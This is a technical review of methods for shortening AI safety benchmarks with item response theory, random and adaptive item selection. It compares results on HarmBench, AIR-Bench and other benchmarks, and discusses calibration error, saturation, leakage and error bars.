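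A developer could train a model on a fixed list, a problem that an adaptive test largely avoids. In *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three models on one version of their short test. The models gained 6 to 8 points on that version but only 0 to 3 on another version with different questions.

### Where the methods come from

Most of this work began with tests of general ability, for which public leaderboards hold results from hundreds or thousands of models. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) grouped similar questions and kept one from each group. It estimated models' full scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, to within about two percentage points on average, using 100 of the test's roughly 14,000 questions.

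Kipnis and colleagues cut six benchmarks from 28,632 questions to 858, using results from more than 5,000 models. They started with random subsets of 350 questions per benchmark, then kept the most informative question at each of many ability levels. The short test predicted a model's average score with a typical error of 0.58 points, compared with 0.80 for the best of 10,000 random subsets of the same size.

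Hofmann and colleagues instead asked whether a short test on one benchmark could predict a model's rank on another benchmark for the same ability. With ten random questions and plain scoring, the prediction was off by 20.0 places on average. Scoring the random questions by ability cut this to 14.1, and also choosing the questions adaptively cut it to 10.1. The change in scoring accounted for more of the improvement than adaptive selection did. With 500 questions, the three errors were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3, so adaptive selection made almost no difference.

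Adaptive selection also avoided faulty questions. An adaptive test of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.01 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.75 in a random test, because a question with a wrong answer key tends to have low discrimination. Adaptive selection should also avoid safety prompts that a judge scores erratically, as long as the judge's errors are unrelated to how safe the models are.

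### Six safety benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues applied all these methods to six safety benchmarks. They took results for four from the HELM Safety leaderboard and ran 29 models on the other two, which cost about $100. One of those two, WMDP, has multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a bioweapon, and a correct answer counts as unsafe.

They held out ten models at random, used the rest to calibrate the items and choose the subsets, and measured rank agreement on the ten. The table gives averages over 70 to 100 such splits. The size shown is the smallest they tried that gave the adaptive test a rank agreement of 0.90, except for SafetyBench, where they stopped at about 3,000 items.

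| Benchmark | Models | Full size | Short test | Adaptive | Greedy Fisher | Anchor Points | DISCO | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
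| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | about 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The AIR-Bench result is the most striking, since adaptive selection cut the benchmark from 5,694 prompts to six, a 99.9% reduction. But random selection achieved most of that reduction: a random subset of 38 prompts, 99.3% fewer than the full set, had a rank agreement of 0.93. Adaptive selection removes at most 32 more prompts per model, and it first needs a calibrated set of items.

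Selection made a bigger practical difference on Anthropic Red Team. The adaptive test needed 51 prompts, while random selection reached only 0.78 with 51 and needed more than 260 to catch up. Scoring random items by ability helped a lot in the capability tests but made almost no difference on AIR-Bench (0.74 against 0.73), probably because Spagliardi and colleagues were trying to reproduce a benchmark's own plain score, not predict results on a different benchmark.

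SafetyBench is the clearest failure. Methods based on item response theory did well with 19 items (about 0.71, against 0.46 for random selection), but the adaptive test was still at 0.70 with 68 items. Random selection had caught up by then, and reached 0.90 with about 556. One possible cause is that the most discriminating items represent only part of a benchmark that spans seven safety categories. The version of greedy selection that spreads its choices over four difficulty levels reached 0.84 with 68 items, which fits this explanation. Noise may also have contributed, because holding out ten models left only 19 models to calibrate more than 11,000 items.

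A rank agreement of 0.90 also leaves room for errors between closely ranked models. If a short test swaps the first and second of ten models, the third and fourth, and so on down the list, it gets the order of all five pairs wrong but still has a rank agreement of 0.94. The six-prompt test can sort safe models from unsafe ones, but it isn't reliable for choosing between two similar models.

*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) measures, for capability tests, the smallest gap between two models' full scores at which a short test ranks them consistently. With ten MMLU questions chosen by the tinyBenchmarks method, the gap was 12.5 percentage points, and with random selection it was larger. With 500 questions, both methods could separate models two points apart. Below about 100 questions, some selection methods had much the same rank correlation as random selection but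 could separate models with closer scores, so rank correlation can understate the value of choosing questions well.

### Predicting when selection will help

Calibrating a benchmark takes effort, so it would be useful to know in advance whether selection will beat a random subset. Spagliardi and colleagues propose a simple diagnostic, the *coefficient of variation* of the items' discriminations:

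$$CV=\frac{\text{standard deviation of }a_j}{\text{mean of }a_j}$$

The choice of items matters little if all are equally sharp, but if a few are much sharper than the rest, a random subset will probably miss them and a good selection method will find them. This would also explain why random selection catches up on AIR-Bench, which has only a few very sharp items. The other methods soon select them all, while larger random subsets start to include them by chance.

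The values were 0.97 for WMDP, 0.93 for SafetyBench, 0.92 for AIR-Bench, 0.69 for Anthropic Red Team, 0.61 for HarmBench and 0.46 for SimpleSafetyTests. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge two exceptions. Selection helped a great deal on SimpleSafetyTests even though it has the lowest value, and random selection did just as well on HarmBench, which has a moderate value.

Two exceptions is a large share of only six benchmarks. At the sizes in the table, the rank correlation between the diagnostic and the adaptive test's lead over the better random baseline is −0.31. It changes to +0.20 if we use the 19-item result for SafetyBench, where selection did help. Neither correlation is good evidence that the diagnostic predicts this lead well.

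The spread of the models' scores may be a better guide to when selecting prompts helps. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models have safety scores above 0.95. If one model fails 1% of the prompts and another fails 4%, they will fail an average of 0.5 and 2 prompts in a random subset of 50, and the less safe model will fail none about 13% of the time. An adaptive test can instead choose the prompts that such models sometimes fail. Scores on SimpleSafetyTests are also crowded near the top, which would explain why selection helps there even though its prompts are all about equally good at distinguishing models.

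HarmBench scores are much more spread out, as the Future of Life Institute's list of six models showed. If two models fail 40% and 10% of the prompts, 17 random prompts will usually be enough to tell which is safer. Small differences between models should make ranking harder, which counts against Spagliardi and colleagues' suggestion that HarmBench is easy to compress because its models differ little.

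### Reproducing scores as well as ranks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues mainly wanted their short tests to predict a model's full score, a stricter goal than ranking. They calibrated the items on 75% of their models and tested the predictions on the other 25%, over 20 random splits. For each short test, they fitted a curve that converts a model's short-test score and estimated ability into a full score. They compared these tests with random subsets that had the same number of items from each benchmark and used the same conversion, so any difference in the results must come from the choice of items.

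They built a fixed test of 25 items for each of the three factors they had found in the eight benchmarks.

| 25-item test | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank agreement, chosen | Rank agreement, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The errors are root mean squared errors, so 0.047 is a typical error of about five percentage points. Compared with using the same number of random items, choosing the items reduced the error by 24% for refusal strictness and 15% for truthfulness, but by only 3% for contextual harm. The three tests contain 75 items, or 1.5% of the total.

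Adaptive tests improved most on random selection when they were short. With about ten items, they predicted scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items, and their rank agreement was between 0.92 and 0.94. With 25 items, the reduction in error was 4% to 21%. With 50, random subsets matched or beat the adaptive tests on five of the eight benchmarks.

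The adaptive test's advantage lasted slightly longer for the average of all eight benchmarks. With 25 items, it had 22% less error than a random subset, which needed about 55 items to match it. For ranking, random selection needed 75 to 100 items to match 25 adaptive ones. The fixed short test beat random selection up to about 50 items and did worse beyond that.

For that average, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores, which run opposite to the refusal scores. With 25 random items, the reversal raised the rank agreement from 0.65 to 0.82, a bigger improvement than any selection method produced.

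The reversed average is easier to reproduce from a few items than the plain average, but that doesn't make it a better measure of safety. It gives models credit for refusing harmless requests, so it measures how strict they are. It is easier to reproduce because its parts all rise and fall together, while the plain average combines opposing tendencies.

### Two results for HarmBench

The two studies seem to disagree about HarmBench. Spagliardi and colleagues found that random selection was as good as adaptive selection once the subset had 17 items, and nearly as good with nine. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that ten adaptive items clearly beat ten random ones.

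Part of the explanation is probably that the studies measured different things. Spagliardi and colleagues compared only rankings, whereas the 18% to 34% advantage concerns errors in the score. When models are far apart, even a fairly inaccurate score ranks them correctly. For example, on the refusal strictness test, which draws partly on HarmBench, choosing the items cut the error by 24% but raised rank agreement only from 0.90 to 0.94. A gain in rank agreement that small could easily vanish in a slightly different sample of models.

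The studies also used different sets of models. Spagliardi and colleagues had 77 from the HELM leaderboard, which left 67 for calibration. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had up to 192, including very small ones, so they could calibrate on roughly twice as many. More models give better estimates of which items are sharp, and adaptive selection depends on those estimates. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' adaptive tests ranked models better, with an agreement of at least 0.92 from ten items, compared with 0.90 from 17 in the other study. But a wider range of models would also raise the agreement, so this doesn't prove that the calibration was better.

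Finally, the two studies used different versions of HarmBench, one with 400 items and the other with 296, and different judges. Ai2 found that HarmBench's requests for copyrighted text are much less related to safety than its other prompts, so the share of these requests in each version could affect how well a few sharp items represent the whole. Neither study isolates the effect of any of these differences. Calculating both rank agreement and score error on both sets of results would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure.

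### Why a small random subset can work

If 38 random prompts rank models almost as well as all 5,694, the other 5,656 add very little to the ranking. Spagliardi and colleagues take the success of small random subsets as a sign of substantial redundancy in AIR-Bench. Kipnis and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about capability tests, where many different random subsets predicted the full scores well. This suggests that most questions carry some information, but much of it is shared, and a modest number of questions captures most of it.

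If results on different items were unrelated, the models' full scores would differ only by luck, and a subset of $k$ items out of $N$ would have a correlation of about $\sqrt{k/N}$ with the full score. For 38 items out of 5,694, that is 0.08. The observed agreement of 0.93 is evidence of redundancy because it is possible only if the items have something in common that puts the models in a consistent order.

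They don't need to have much in common, though. If two items have an average correlation of $\bar r$ across models, a random subset of a large benchmark has a correlation with the full score of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}}$$

For 38 items to reach 0.93, $\bar r$ needs to be only about 0.14. The same value predicts 0.71 for six random items, close to the 0.73 that Spagliardi and colleagues observed. The formula is for ordinary correlation, so it is only approximate for ranks. At a correlation of 0.14, the result on one prompt accounts for about 2% of the variance in the result on another. Two typical AIR-Bench prompts therefore overlap very little, and the ranking becomes stable because the weak signals from many prompts add up.

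A random subset that reproduces the full benchmark's ranking is evidence that the benchmark has more prompts than it needs to rank models, but not that the prompts are copies or that a tester could delete most of them. A subset of 38 prompts leaves at least 276 of AIR-Bench's 314 risk categories untested, and an adaptive test of six prompts leaves at least 308 untested. A model with an unusual weakness in one of those categories would keep its place in the ranking, and testers would miss the weakness.

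### Unlucky subsets

The figures for random selection are averages over many draws, but a tester who adopts a random subset reuses a single draw. *HoloCosm* (2026) repeated random selection ten times on each of three benchmarks, keeping 10% to 50% of the items, and found that some draws were considerably better than others.

Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied how well subsets reproduce full benchmark scores in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, using 70 text, image and agent benchmarks. On average, random selection was hard to beat. With 10% of the items from 44 text benchmarks, its mean error was 3.2 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for tinyBenchmarks and 6.8 for Anchor Points. Most random draws came close to the true scores, but a few were far off.

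The tail exists because models tend to fail on the same items. If a random subset happens to contain too many hard prompts, it is too hard for nearly every model, and all their scores drop together. Ling and colleagues give the typical size of this common shift as

$$s=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{N-k}{k(N-1)}}\;\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one model's results across items, $M$ is the number of models, and $\rho$ is the average correlation between two models' results. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts, 77 models each fail about 10% of them ($\sigma=0.3$), and $\rho$ is 0.4. With 50 random prompts, $s$ is 2.6 percentage points, so about one in twenty such samples will give an average failure rate below 5% or above 15%. Testing more models barely helps, because $s$ stays at 2.6 points however large $M$ becomes.

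In their remedy, BestRand, the tester runs a few probe models on a larger random pool of items, draws many random subsets from the pool, and keeps the one on which the probe models' average scores are closest to their averages for the whole pool. With 10% of the items from the text benchmarks, this reduced the mean error from 3.2 to 2.7 points. A tester who already has a response matrix can use its models as probes and check thousands of subsets without running any new prompts.

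### Same ranking, different failure rate

A subset of prompts can rank models almost exactly as the full benchmark does and still overstate or understate every failure rate, because a shift that affects all models equally doesn't change their order. A tester who checks only the ranking won't notice the error.

Methods that select informative items make this much worse, because they avoid prompts that almost every model passes. If every model passes 900 of a benchmark's 1,000 prompts, and model A fails 60 of the other 100 while model B fails 30, their failure rates are 6% and 3%. A 20-item test drawn from those 100 prompts would rank the two models correctly, but A would fail about 60% of it and B about 30%. DISCO has this problem by design, because it prioritizes prompts that half of the models fail.

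The raw failure rate in an adaptive test is a poor measure of a model's safety. The test is designed to give each model prompts it has an even chance of passing. If the benchmark has enough of these prompts, a very safe model and a very unsafe one will both fail about half of the prompts they get, but the safer model's prompts will be harder.

To recover a failure rate, the tester has to predict the responses to the prompts that the test skipped. Maia Polo and colleagues do this with the fitted item response model:

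$$\widehat{\text{score}}(m)=\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{j\in S}x_{mj}+\sum_{j\notin S}\hat P_{mj}\Big)$$

where $S$ is the set of items used and $\hat P_{mj}$ is the predicted probability that the model passes item $j$. The failure rate is one minus this score. When $S$ is small, nearly all of the estimate comes from predictions, so an error in the item response model goes straight into the result.

Maia Polo and colleagues therefore mix this estimate with the observed average on the short test. If the items are a random sample, the observed average gets a weight of

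$$\lambda=\frac{b^2}{b^2+\sigma^2/k}$$

where $b$ is the typical bias of the predictions and $\sigma^2/k$ is the sampling variance of the observed average. With a bias of two percentage points and $\sigma=0.3$, the observed average gets a weight of 31% for a test of 100 items and 82% for a test of 1,000. The longer the test, the less it has to rely on the model's assumptions.

Li, Tang and colleagues used the prediction formula to convert adaptive results into ordinary scores. With 30 to 70 items, the average error was about 2 percentage points on TruthfulQA and HellaSwag (a test of common sense) and 5 points on WinoGrande (a test of working out what pronouns refer to). A hundred random items gave nearly the same errors, so the adaptive test used fewer items but wasn't more accurate.

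Whether an error of two percentage points is acceptable depends on the model's failure rate. It makes little difference for a model that fails 40% of HarmBench. On Anthropic Red Team, where most of the models fail less than 5% of prompts, the same error could make a 3% failure rate look like 1% or 5%. The 51 adaptive prompts that rank those models well may therefore be too few to estimate how often any one of them fails.

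## Can item estimates from past models be trusted on new ones?

To build a short test, researchers estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination from models they have already tested. These estimates work well enough to rank other models of the same kind and period. They are much less reliable for individual items, especially the ones that look most informative. The two main IRT studies of safety prompts did not check their estimates on a later generation of models. Unreliable estimates mainly affect rankings, but they also affect failure rates when a tester uses them to predict responses to prompts that a short test skipped.

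### Few models and many items

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that human tests usually have thousands of test-takers, while AI evaluations have far more items and far fewer models. Spagliardi and colleagues had 29 models and 11,435 items for SafetyBench. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks using 12 models. Twelve models can produce only 4,096 different patterns of passes and failures, so the responses cannot distinguish most of those items from one another.

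In the simulations in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), adding items improved the ability estimates but did little for the item estimates, which needed more models. Running the same models again doesn't help much either. Takayama and Shimizu explain that repeated runs reduce the noise in one model's results but don't add another model to the sample.

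The table gives a rough calculation of how the standard error of the estimated discrimination depends on the number of models, for an item whose true discrimination is 1. These figures are a best case because the calculation assumes that abilities follow a bell curve and that the researcher already knows them exactly.

| Models | Item that half of the models pass | Item that 93% of the models pass |
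|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| 170 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 3,000 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

With 30 models, an item of average sharpness could easily look useless or twice as sharp as it is. Items that nearly every model passes are common in safety tests and are even harder to estimate.

Models also come in families. Seven developers made 122 of the 192 models in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study, and some of the rest are modified versions of those developers' models. Two entries seem to be the same model under different names. Takayama and Shimizu warn that their standard errors assume independence, which related models violate. If the results of Alibaba's 36 Qwen models on an item had a correlation of only 0.1 among models of equal ability, those 36 models would provide about as much information on the item as eight unrelated ones.

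Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, chose 114 models, no two of which had results with a correlation of 0.8 or more. This rule excludes near-copies, but it could also exclude unrelated models that happen to pass and fail the same items.

### Testing the estimates on simulated data

Nobody knows the true discrimination of a real prompt, but researchers can check estimation methods on artificial data, for which they choose the true values. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) did this in 18,000 simulation conditions. They took item values and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, generated artificial response matrices under three common IRT models, and tried to recover the original values with four estimation methods.

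The four methods were:

- marginal maximum likelihood, which averages over an assumed ability curve
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of values
- variational inference, a faster approximation
- a neural network that Zhou and colleagues designed for the purpose

The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The scalable methods could still run, but their item estimates and rankings could be unreliable when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve. According to Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues found that 30 test-takers were too few to recover item values well.

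Simulations in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* gave similar results. A standard program called mirt failed with 2,000 and 5,000 items. It could also fail when two items had nearly identical columns of data, so near-duplicate prompts can stop the software from working. Another program, py-irt, ran but was substantially less accurate than the alternatives.

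Spagliardi and colleagues used py-irt with variational inference and had only 29 models for two of their six benchmarks, so these warnings apply to their item estimates. Their fitted model reproduced the share of models passing each item, with a typical error of at most four percentage points, but they note that this check used the same data as the fit. It is also a weak test of discrimination, because items with high and low discrimination can have the same pass rate.

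Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, a textbook chapter, is more favourable and says that the one- and two-parameter models fit AI data well. Both views can be right, because a model can describe a whole response matrix well even if its estimates for many individual items are poor.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues recommend that researchers test their own fit with a simulation. The researcher treats the fitted values as the truth, generates artificial responses for the same number of models and items, fits the model to those responses, and checks whether this recovers the original values. Bulut did something similar for coding agents, simulating leaderboards with about 27 or 54 agents and 200 or 500 tasks. The estimated task difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones.

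Bulut used the one-parameter model, which doesn't estimate discrimination, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the poor results for 30 test-takers. On real results from 166 coding agents, ability estimates from the one- and two-parameter models had a correlation of 0.995. An adaptive test that used only difficulties also estimated the agents' abilities from 25 tasks, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with those from the full set. A tester with a few dozen models may therefore do better to drop discrimination. The test could then no longer favour sharp items, but it would avoid favouring items that look sharp only by luck.

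The simulation check alone cannot show that the estimates are trustworthy, because the simulated data follow the IRT model and so contain no duplicate prompts or families of related models.

### Why the sharpest-looking items disappoint

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked their item estimates on real data by randomly dividing the models into two halves and fitting each half separately. They then picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and looked up the same items in the other. Averaged over ten splits, these items kept only 28% of their fitted discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench.

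The top-ranked items will inevitably lose some of their estimated discrimination on new models, because chance error can raise an item's estimate above its true value. Suppose all 520 AdvBench items had a true discrimination of 1 and the estimates had a standard error of 0.3. The 25 highest estimates would average about 1.6 by chance alone. In the other half of the models, the same items would average 1.0, or about 62% of their original estimates.

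Keeping only 28% requires much larger errors, which probably come from items that very few models fail. If only one model fails an item and that model is the least safe in its half, a vertical step fits the results perfectly and the estimated discrimination grows without limit. In the other half, the one model that fails the item may be fairly safe, and the same item will look useless. AdvBench should have many such items, since most models refuse nearly all of it.

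Methods that choose the most informative items tend to select items whose discrimination was overestimated. Fisher information depends on the square of discrimination, so an item whose actual discrimination is 28% of the fitted value provides only about 8% of the calculated information for a model whose ability matches the item's difficulty.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' remedy was to add priors. With a log-normal prior on discrimination, the computer no longer maximises the likelihood $L$ alone. It maximises

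$$\log L-\sum_j\frac{(\log a_j-\mu)^2}{2\tau^2}$$

where $\mu$ sets the typical value and $\tau$ sets how far an item can stray from it. With $\mu=0$ and $\tau=1$, a discrimination of 10 needs to fit the responses about 14 times better than a discrimination of 1 to be preferred. A discrimination of 100 needs to fit about 40,000 times better. A prior on the items' intercepts similarly limits extreme difficulties.

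With these priors, the top 25 items kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench, while most other estimates hardly changed. This is a big improvement, but if a test made of the top AdvBench items had a reported standard error of 0.30, its actual standard error would still be about 0.44.

The higher percentages also overstate the improvement somewhat. Priors pull the estimates in both halves towards the same value, which makes them agree more even if they contain no more information. A prior strong enough to set every discrimination to 1 would give 100% agreement and make selection pointless. The correlation between the two halves' estimates would be a better measure, because it would show whether the same items stand out in both. Better evidence for the priors is that the selected items beat random ones on held-out models when tests were short.

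Land and Bikel used limits instead of priors, keeping every discrimination between 1/15 and 15 and every difficulty between −2 and 2. They also estimated the models' abilities first, using one shared discrimination for each group of items, so that a few badly estimated items could not distort the scale.

### Abilities near the ceiling

On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models have safety scores above 0.95, but their fitted abilities range from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues take this as a sign that IRT can distinguish models with similar safety scores. They cite two models with scores of 0.957 and 0.999 whose abilities differ by nearly five units.

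The benchmark has 1,000 items, so these two models failed 43 prompts and one prompt. That difference is real, and the plain score shows it too. IRT mainly changes the scale. When a model passes almost everything, its chance of failing an item is about $e^{-a(\theta-b)}$. If all items had the same discrimination $a$, a model with $F$ failures would have an ability of roughly

$$\theta\approx\frac{\text{constant}-\ln F}{a}$$

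Each halving of the number of failures therefore adds the same amount to the ability. The gap between 43 failures and one is nearly five units, or about 0.9 units per halving. Going from 40 failures to 20 adds the same 0.9 as going from two to one, although only one response changes in the second case.

By this formula, models with five failures and one failure would differ by about two units. But if two equally safe models fail six prompts between them, the split will be five to one or more uneven 22% of the time. Models in the upper part of the range therefore have too few failures to rank them. For a model with one failure, a single mistake by the judge could double the count or reduce it to zero. Verdicts can also change when a tester runs the same prompts again, and even one or two changes would move a very safe model far along the range.

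The prior also matters more for models with high ability. If a model passes every item, a higher ability always fits its responses slightly better, so only the prior keeps the estimate finite. Spagliardi and colleagues assumed a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which puts about 12% of models above 1.19. On Anthropic Red Team, at least 87% of models are above that level. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues found that this kind of mismatch could make estimates unreliable.

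A tester who wants to rank the safest models needs prompts that these models fail more often. Choosing more cleverly among prompts they nearly always pass can help only a little.

### Ability is not the average score

Even a perfect estimate of a model's ability measures something different from its average score. An average weights all items equally, while IRT gives more weight to items that better separate models of different ability. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that every evaluation depends on a theory of what a higher score means, and that evaluators seldom state this theory.

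A model can have a higher score than another but a lower estimated ability. Suppose four items have a difficulty of 0, two with a discrimination of 2 and two with a discrimination of 0.5. Model A passes both high-discrimination items and fails the other two. Model C passes both low-discrimination items and one high-discrimination item. C scores 75% and A scores 50%, but with a standard normal prior, C's estimated ability is only 0.16, compared with 0.51 for A.

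Jo and Wilson compared average score and ability on seven small open models and eight language and reasoning tasks, using several wordings of each question. The two measures mostly ranked the models the same way, though ability separated some models more clearly. One model had the same average score on two tasks but a lower ability on the one with easier questions.

The objection has little effect on rankings when every model takes the full test. In Spagliardi and colleagues' data, the two measures ranked the models in nearly the same order under that condition. The objection matters more on a short test, where a few weights decide the result and some of them are wrong. It also matters when someone reads ability as a measure of risk. An ability of 2 isn't an estimate of how often a model will give a harmful answer, so a tester who wants to know that should report a failure rate.

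Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators would state what a higher score means and which sources of variation they averaged over or held fixed. Evaluators would also check, where feasible, whether the conclusions hold under another theory. For a short safety test, the simplest such check is to rank the models by both measures and report any whose rank differs.

### What happens when models improve

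An item can stop being useful even if its difficulty and discrimination stay the same, because it provides almost no information about models whose ability is far above its difficulty. IRT accounts for this correctly, and an adaptive test will move on to harder items until none are left.

This process, called saturation, is already common in safety testing. *Position* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites RealToxicityPrompts, a test of whether models produce toxic text. By 2023 it could no longer distinguish several versions of GPT, but safety researchers were still using it widely after 2024. Land and Bikel had to remove 1,685 of their roughly 21,000 items because all the text-generating models gave the same answer. Most were items that every model got right, and a large share were safety prompts.

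A worse problem arises when the item's curve itself changes. If developers train a model on a difficult prompt, the model will pass it regardless of how safe it is in general, but scoring with the old estimates will still count the pass as strong evidence of safety. Suppose a model has an estimated ability of 0, based on a total information of 4, and then passes a leaked item with a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 2. This one pass raises the estimate by 0.48, almost a full standard error.

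A developer can train a model on 25 public prompts far more easily than on 5,000, and the questions in Kipnis and colleagues' short test proved easy to train on. Adaptive selection gives only limited protection against this when a test is very short. If the test always starts at the same ability estimate and picks the most informative prompt each time, there is one possible first prompt, up to two possible second prompts, up to four possible third prompts and so on. The six-prompt version of AIR-Bench can therefore use at most 63 of the 5,694 prompts, and anyone with the item estimates could list them.

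Leaks are hard to prove, but Land and Bikel found a clue while looking for items with wrong reference answers. One reward model, which scores other models' responses, agreed with 78% of the wrong answers, compared with 38% for its peers. A model that has learned a benchmark's mistakes was probably trained on the benchmark or on data that closely resemble it, but Land and Bikel could not tell which.

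A model can also change while keeping the same name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran TruthfulQA twice on one online model, two months apart, and 33.6% of the verdicts differed, compared with the 2.0% expected from ordinary variation. So a response matrix can go out of date even for the models in it.

### The missing test on newer models

Calibration pools tend to lack the models that testers most want to measure. Of the two main safety studies, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' has the larger pool, but its newest Claude models are Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and it includes small versions of GPT-5 but not the full-size one. A pool without the safest models gives little information about which prompts would separate them.

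Both studies also chose their held-out models at random. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues held out a quarter of their models, about 27 of the 36 Qwen models would typically have stayed in the calibration set. Testing the other nine shows whether the estimates carry over to closely related models, which is easier than predicting results for an unfamiliar one. The split-half test has the same limitation. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that the same items will remain informative for future models.

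Researchers could run a harder test by calibrating on models released before a certain date and evaluating on later ones, or by leaving out one developer's whole model family and evaluating on that. Both studies already have the response matrices needed, so neither check would require running new prompts. Until someone does this, the reported accuracy of short tests applies to models much like those in the pool.

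### Keeping a short test usable

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues describe how exam designers try out new questions on a representative sample before using them, then watch for changes in the results. A question that suddenly becomes easier may have leaked. A safety tester could check an item in the same way, by estimating new models' abilities from the other items and comparing the predicted number of passes with the actual number. If 20 unrelated models each have a 60% chance of passing an item, the probability that all 20 pass by luck is about one in 27,000.

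Such a change can happen without cheating, though, because developers may have fixed the weakness that the prompt exposed, as safety testing is meant to help them do. New prompts that test the same weakness in different words can help show whether they did, since a model that only memorised the original will often fail them.

Recalibration means fitting the items again with newer models included. A new fit usually sets the average of the new pool to 0, even if those models are much safer than the old ones. To compare results over time, the researcher needs some models that appear in both fits, and converts the scale with

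$$\theta_{\text{old}}=A\,\theta_{\text{new}}+B$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the values that give the shared models the same mean and standard deviation in both fits. If the shared models average 1.5 on the old scale and 0 on the new one, with equal spread, then converting new abilities to the old scale means adding 1.5 to each. The shared models must not have changed between the two fits, so downloaded copies are safer than online services.

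Rotation, which means regularly replacing some of the items, limits how long a leaked prompt can do damage. But IRT can't predict responses to an item it has not yet characterised, as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes. Each new prompt therefore needs results from many models first, unless researchers can predict its difficulty from its text. Rotation may also not be enough. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a textbook chapter on evaluations that developers try to game, explains that new items remain exploitable if developers know their source, because they can train on that source without seeing the exact prompts.

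A secret item bank offers more protection, but testing a closed model through its developer's online service sends the prompts to the developer. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from searching the collection for near-duplicates or faulty scoring rules, and Jiang, Zhang and colleagues argue that evaluation needs more public item-level data, including the items themselves. A reasonable compromise is to publish the response matrix immediately and the text of each prompt when it is retired from the test. The matrix alone is enough to refit the IRT model, look for dependent items and run Land and Bikel's check for wrong answers.

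Testers can check the old estimates by adding a few randomly chosen prompts to each short test. Suppose the estimates give a new model a 90% chance of passing each of 30 random prompts, but it passes only 21. If the estimates were right, a result that low would occur about once in 500 tests, so the tester should stop relying on them for that model and run a larger random sample instead.

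## What do duplicates do to error bars and to a result of zero failures?

A failure rate needs an error bar, and the usual formula for one assumes that the prompts are independent. If a model fails a share $p$ of $n$ independent prompts, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model fails 10% of 520 independent prompts, the standard error of its failure rate is 1.3 percentage points. When prompts repeat one another, the true standard error is larger, and a run with no failures is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Repetition often leaves model rankings unchanged, but it is more likely to distort failure rates and claims based on them.

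### The design effect

Suppose a collection consists of clusters of $m$ similar prompts, such as ten wordings of one request. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between one model's results on two prompts from the same cluster. It is 1 if the model always treats a whole cluster alike, and 0 if its result on one prompt doesn't help predict its result on another. (The correlation $\phi$ used earlier compares two prompts across many models. Here there is only one model, and $\rho$ describes pairs of prompts across many clusters.)

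Each prompt shares some of its luck with $m-1$ others. This multiplies the variance of the average by a factor that survey statisticians call the *design effect*, and dividing the number of prompts by it gives the *effective sample size*:

$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho,\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Kaur applies this to red-teaming collections. With 520 prompts in clusters of ten and a correlation of 0.1 within clusters, the design effect is 1.9 and the effective sample size is about 274. The standard error for a 10% failure rate rises from 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points. These values are illustrative, and real correlations can be higher than 0.1. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 responses to each of 120 prompts. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the 2,400 responses had an effective sample size of only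 407.

When clusters differ in size, the average size is the wrong value for $m$, because most prompts belong to the larger clusters. The correct value is

$$m=\frac{\sum_c n_c^2}{\sum_c n_c}$$

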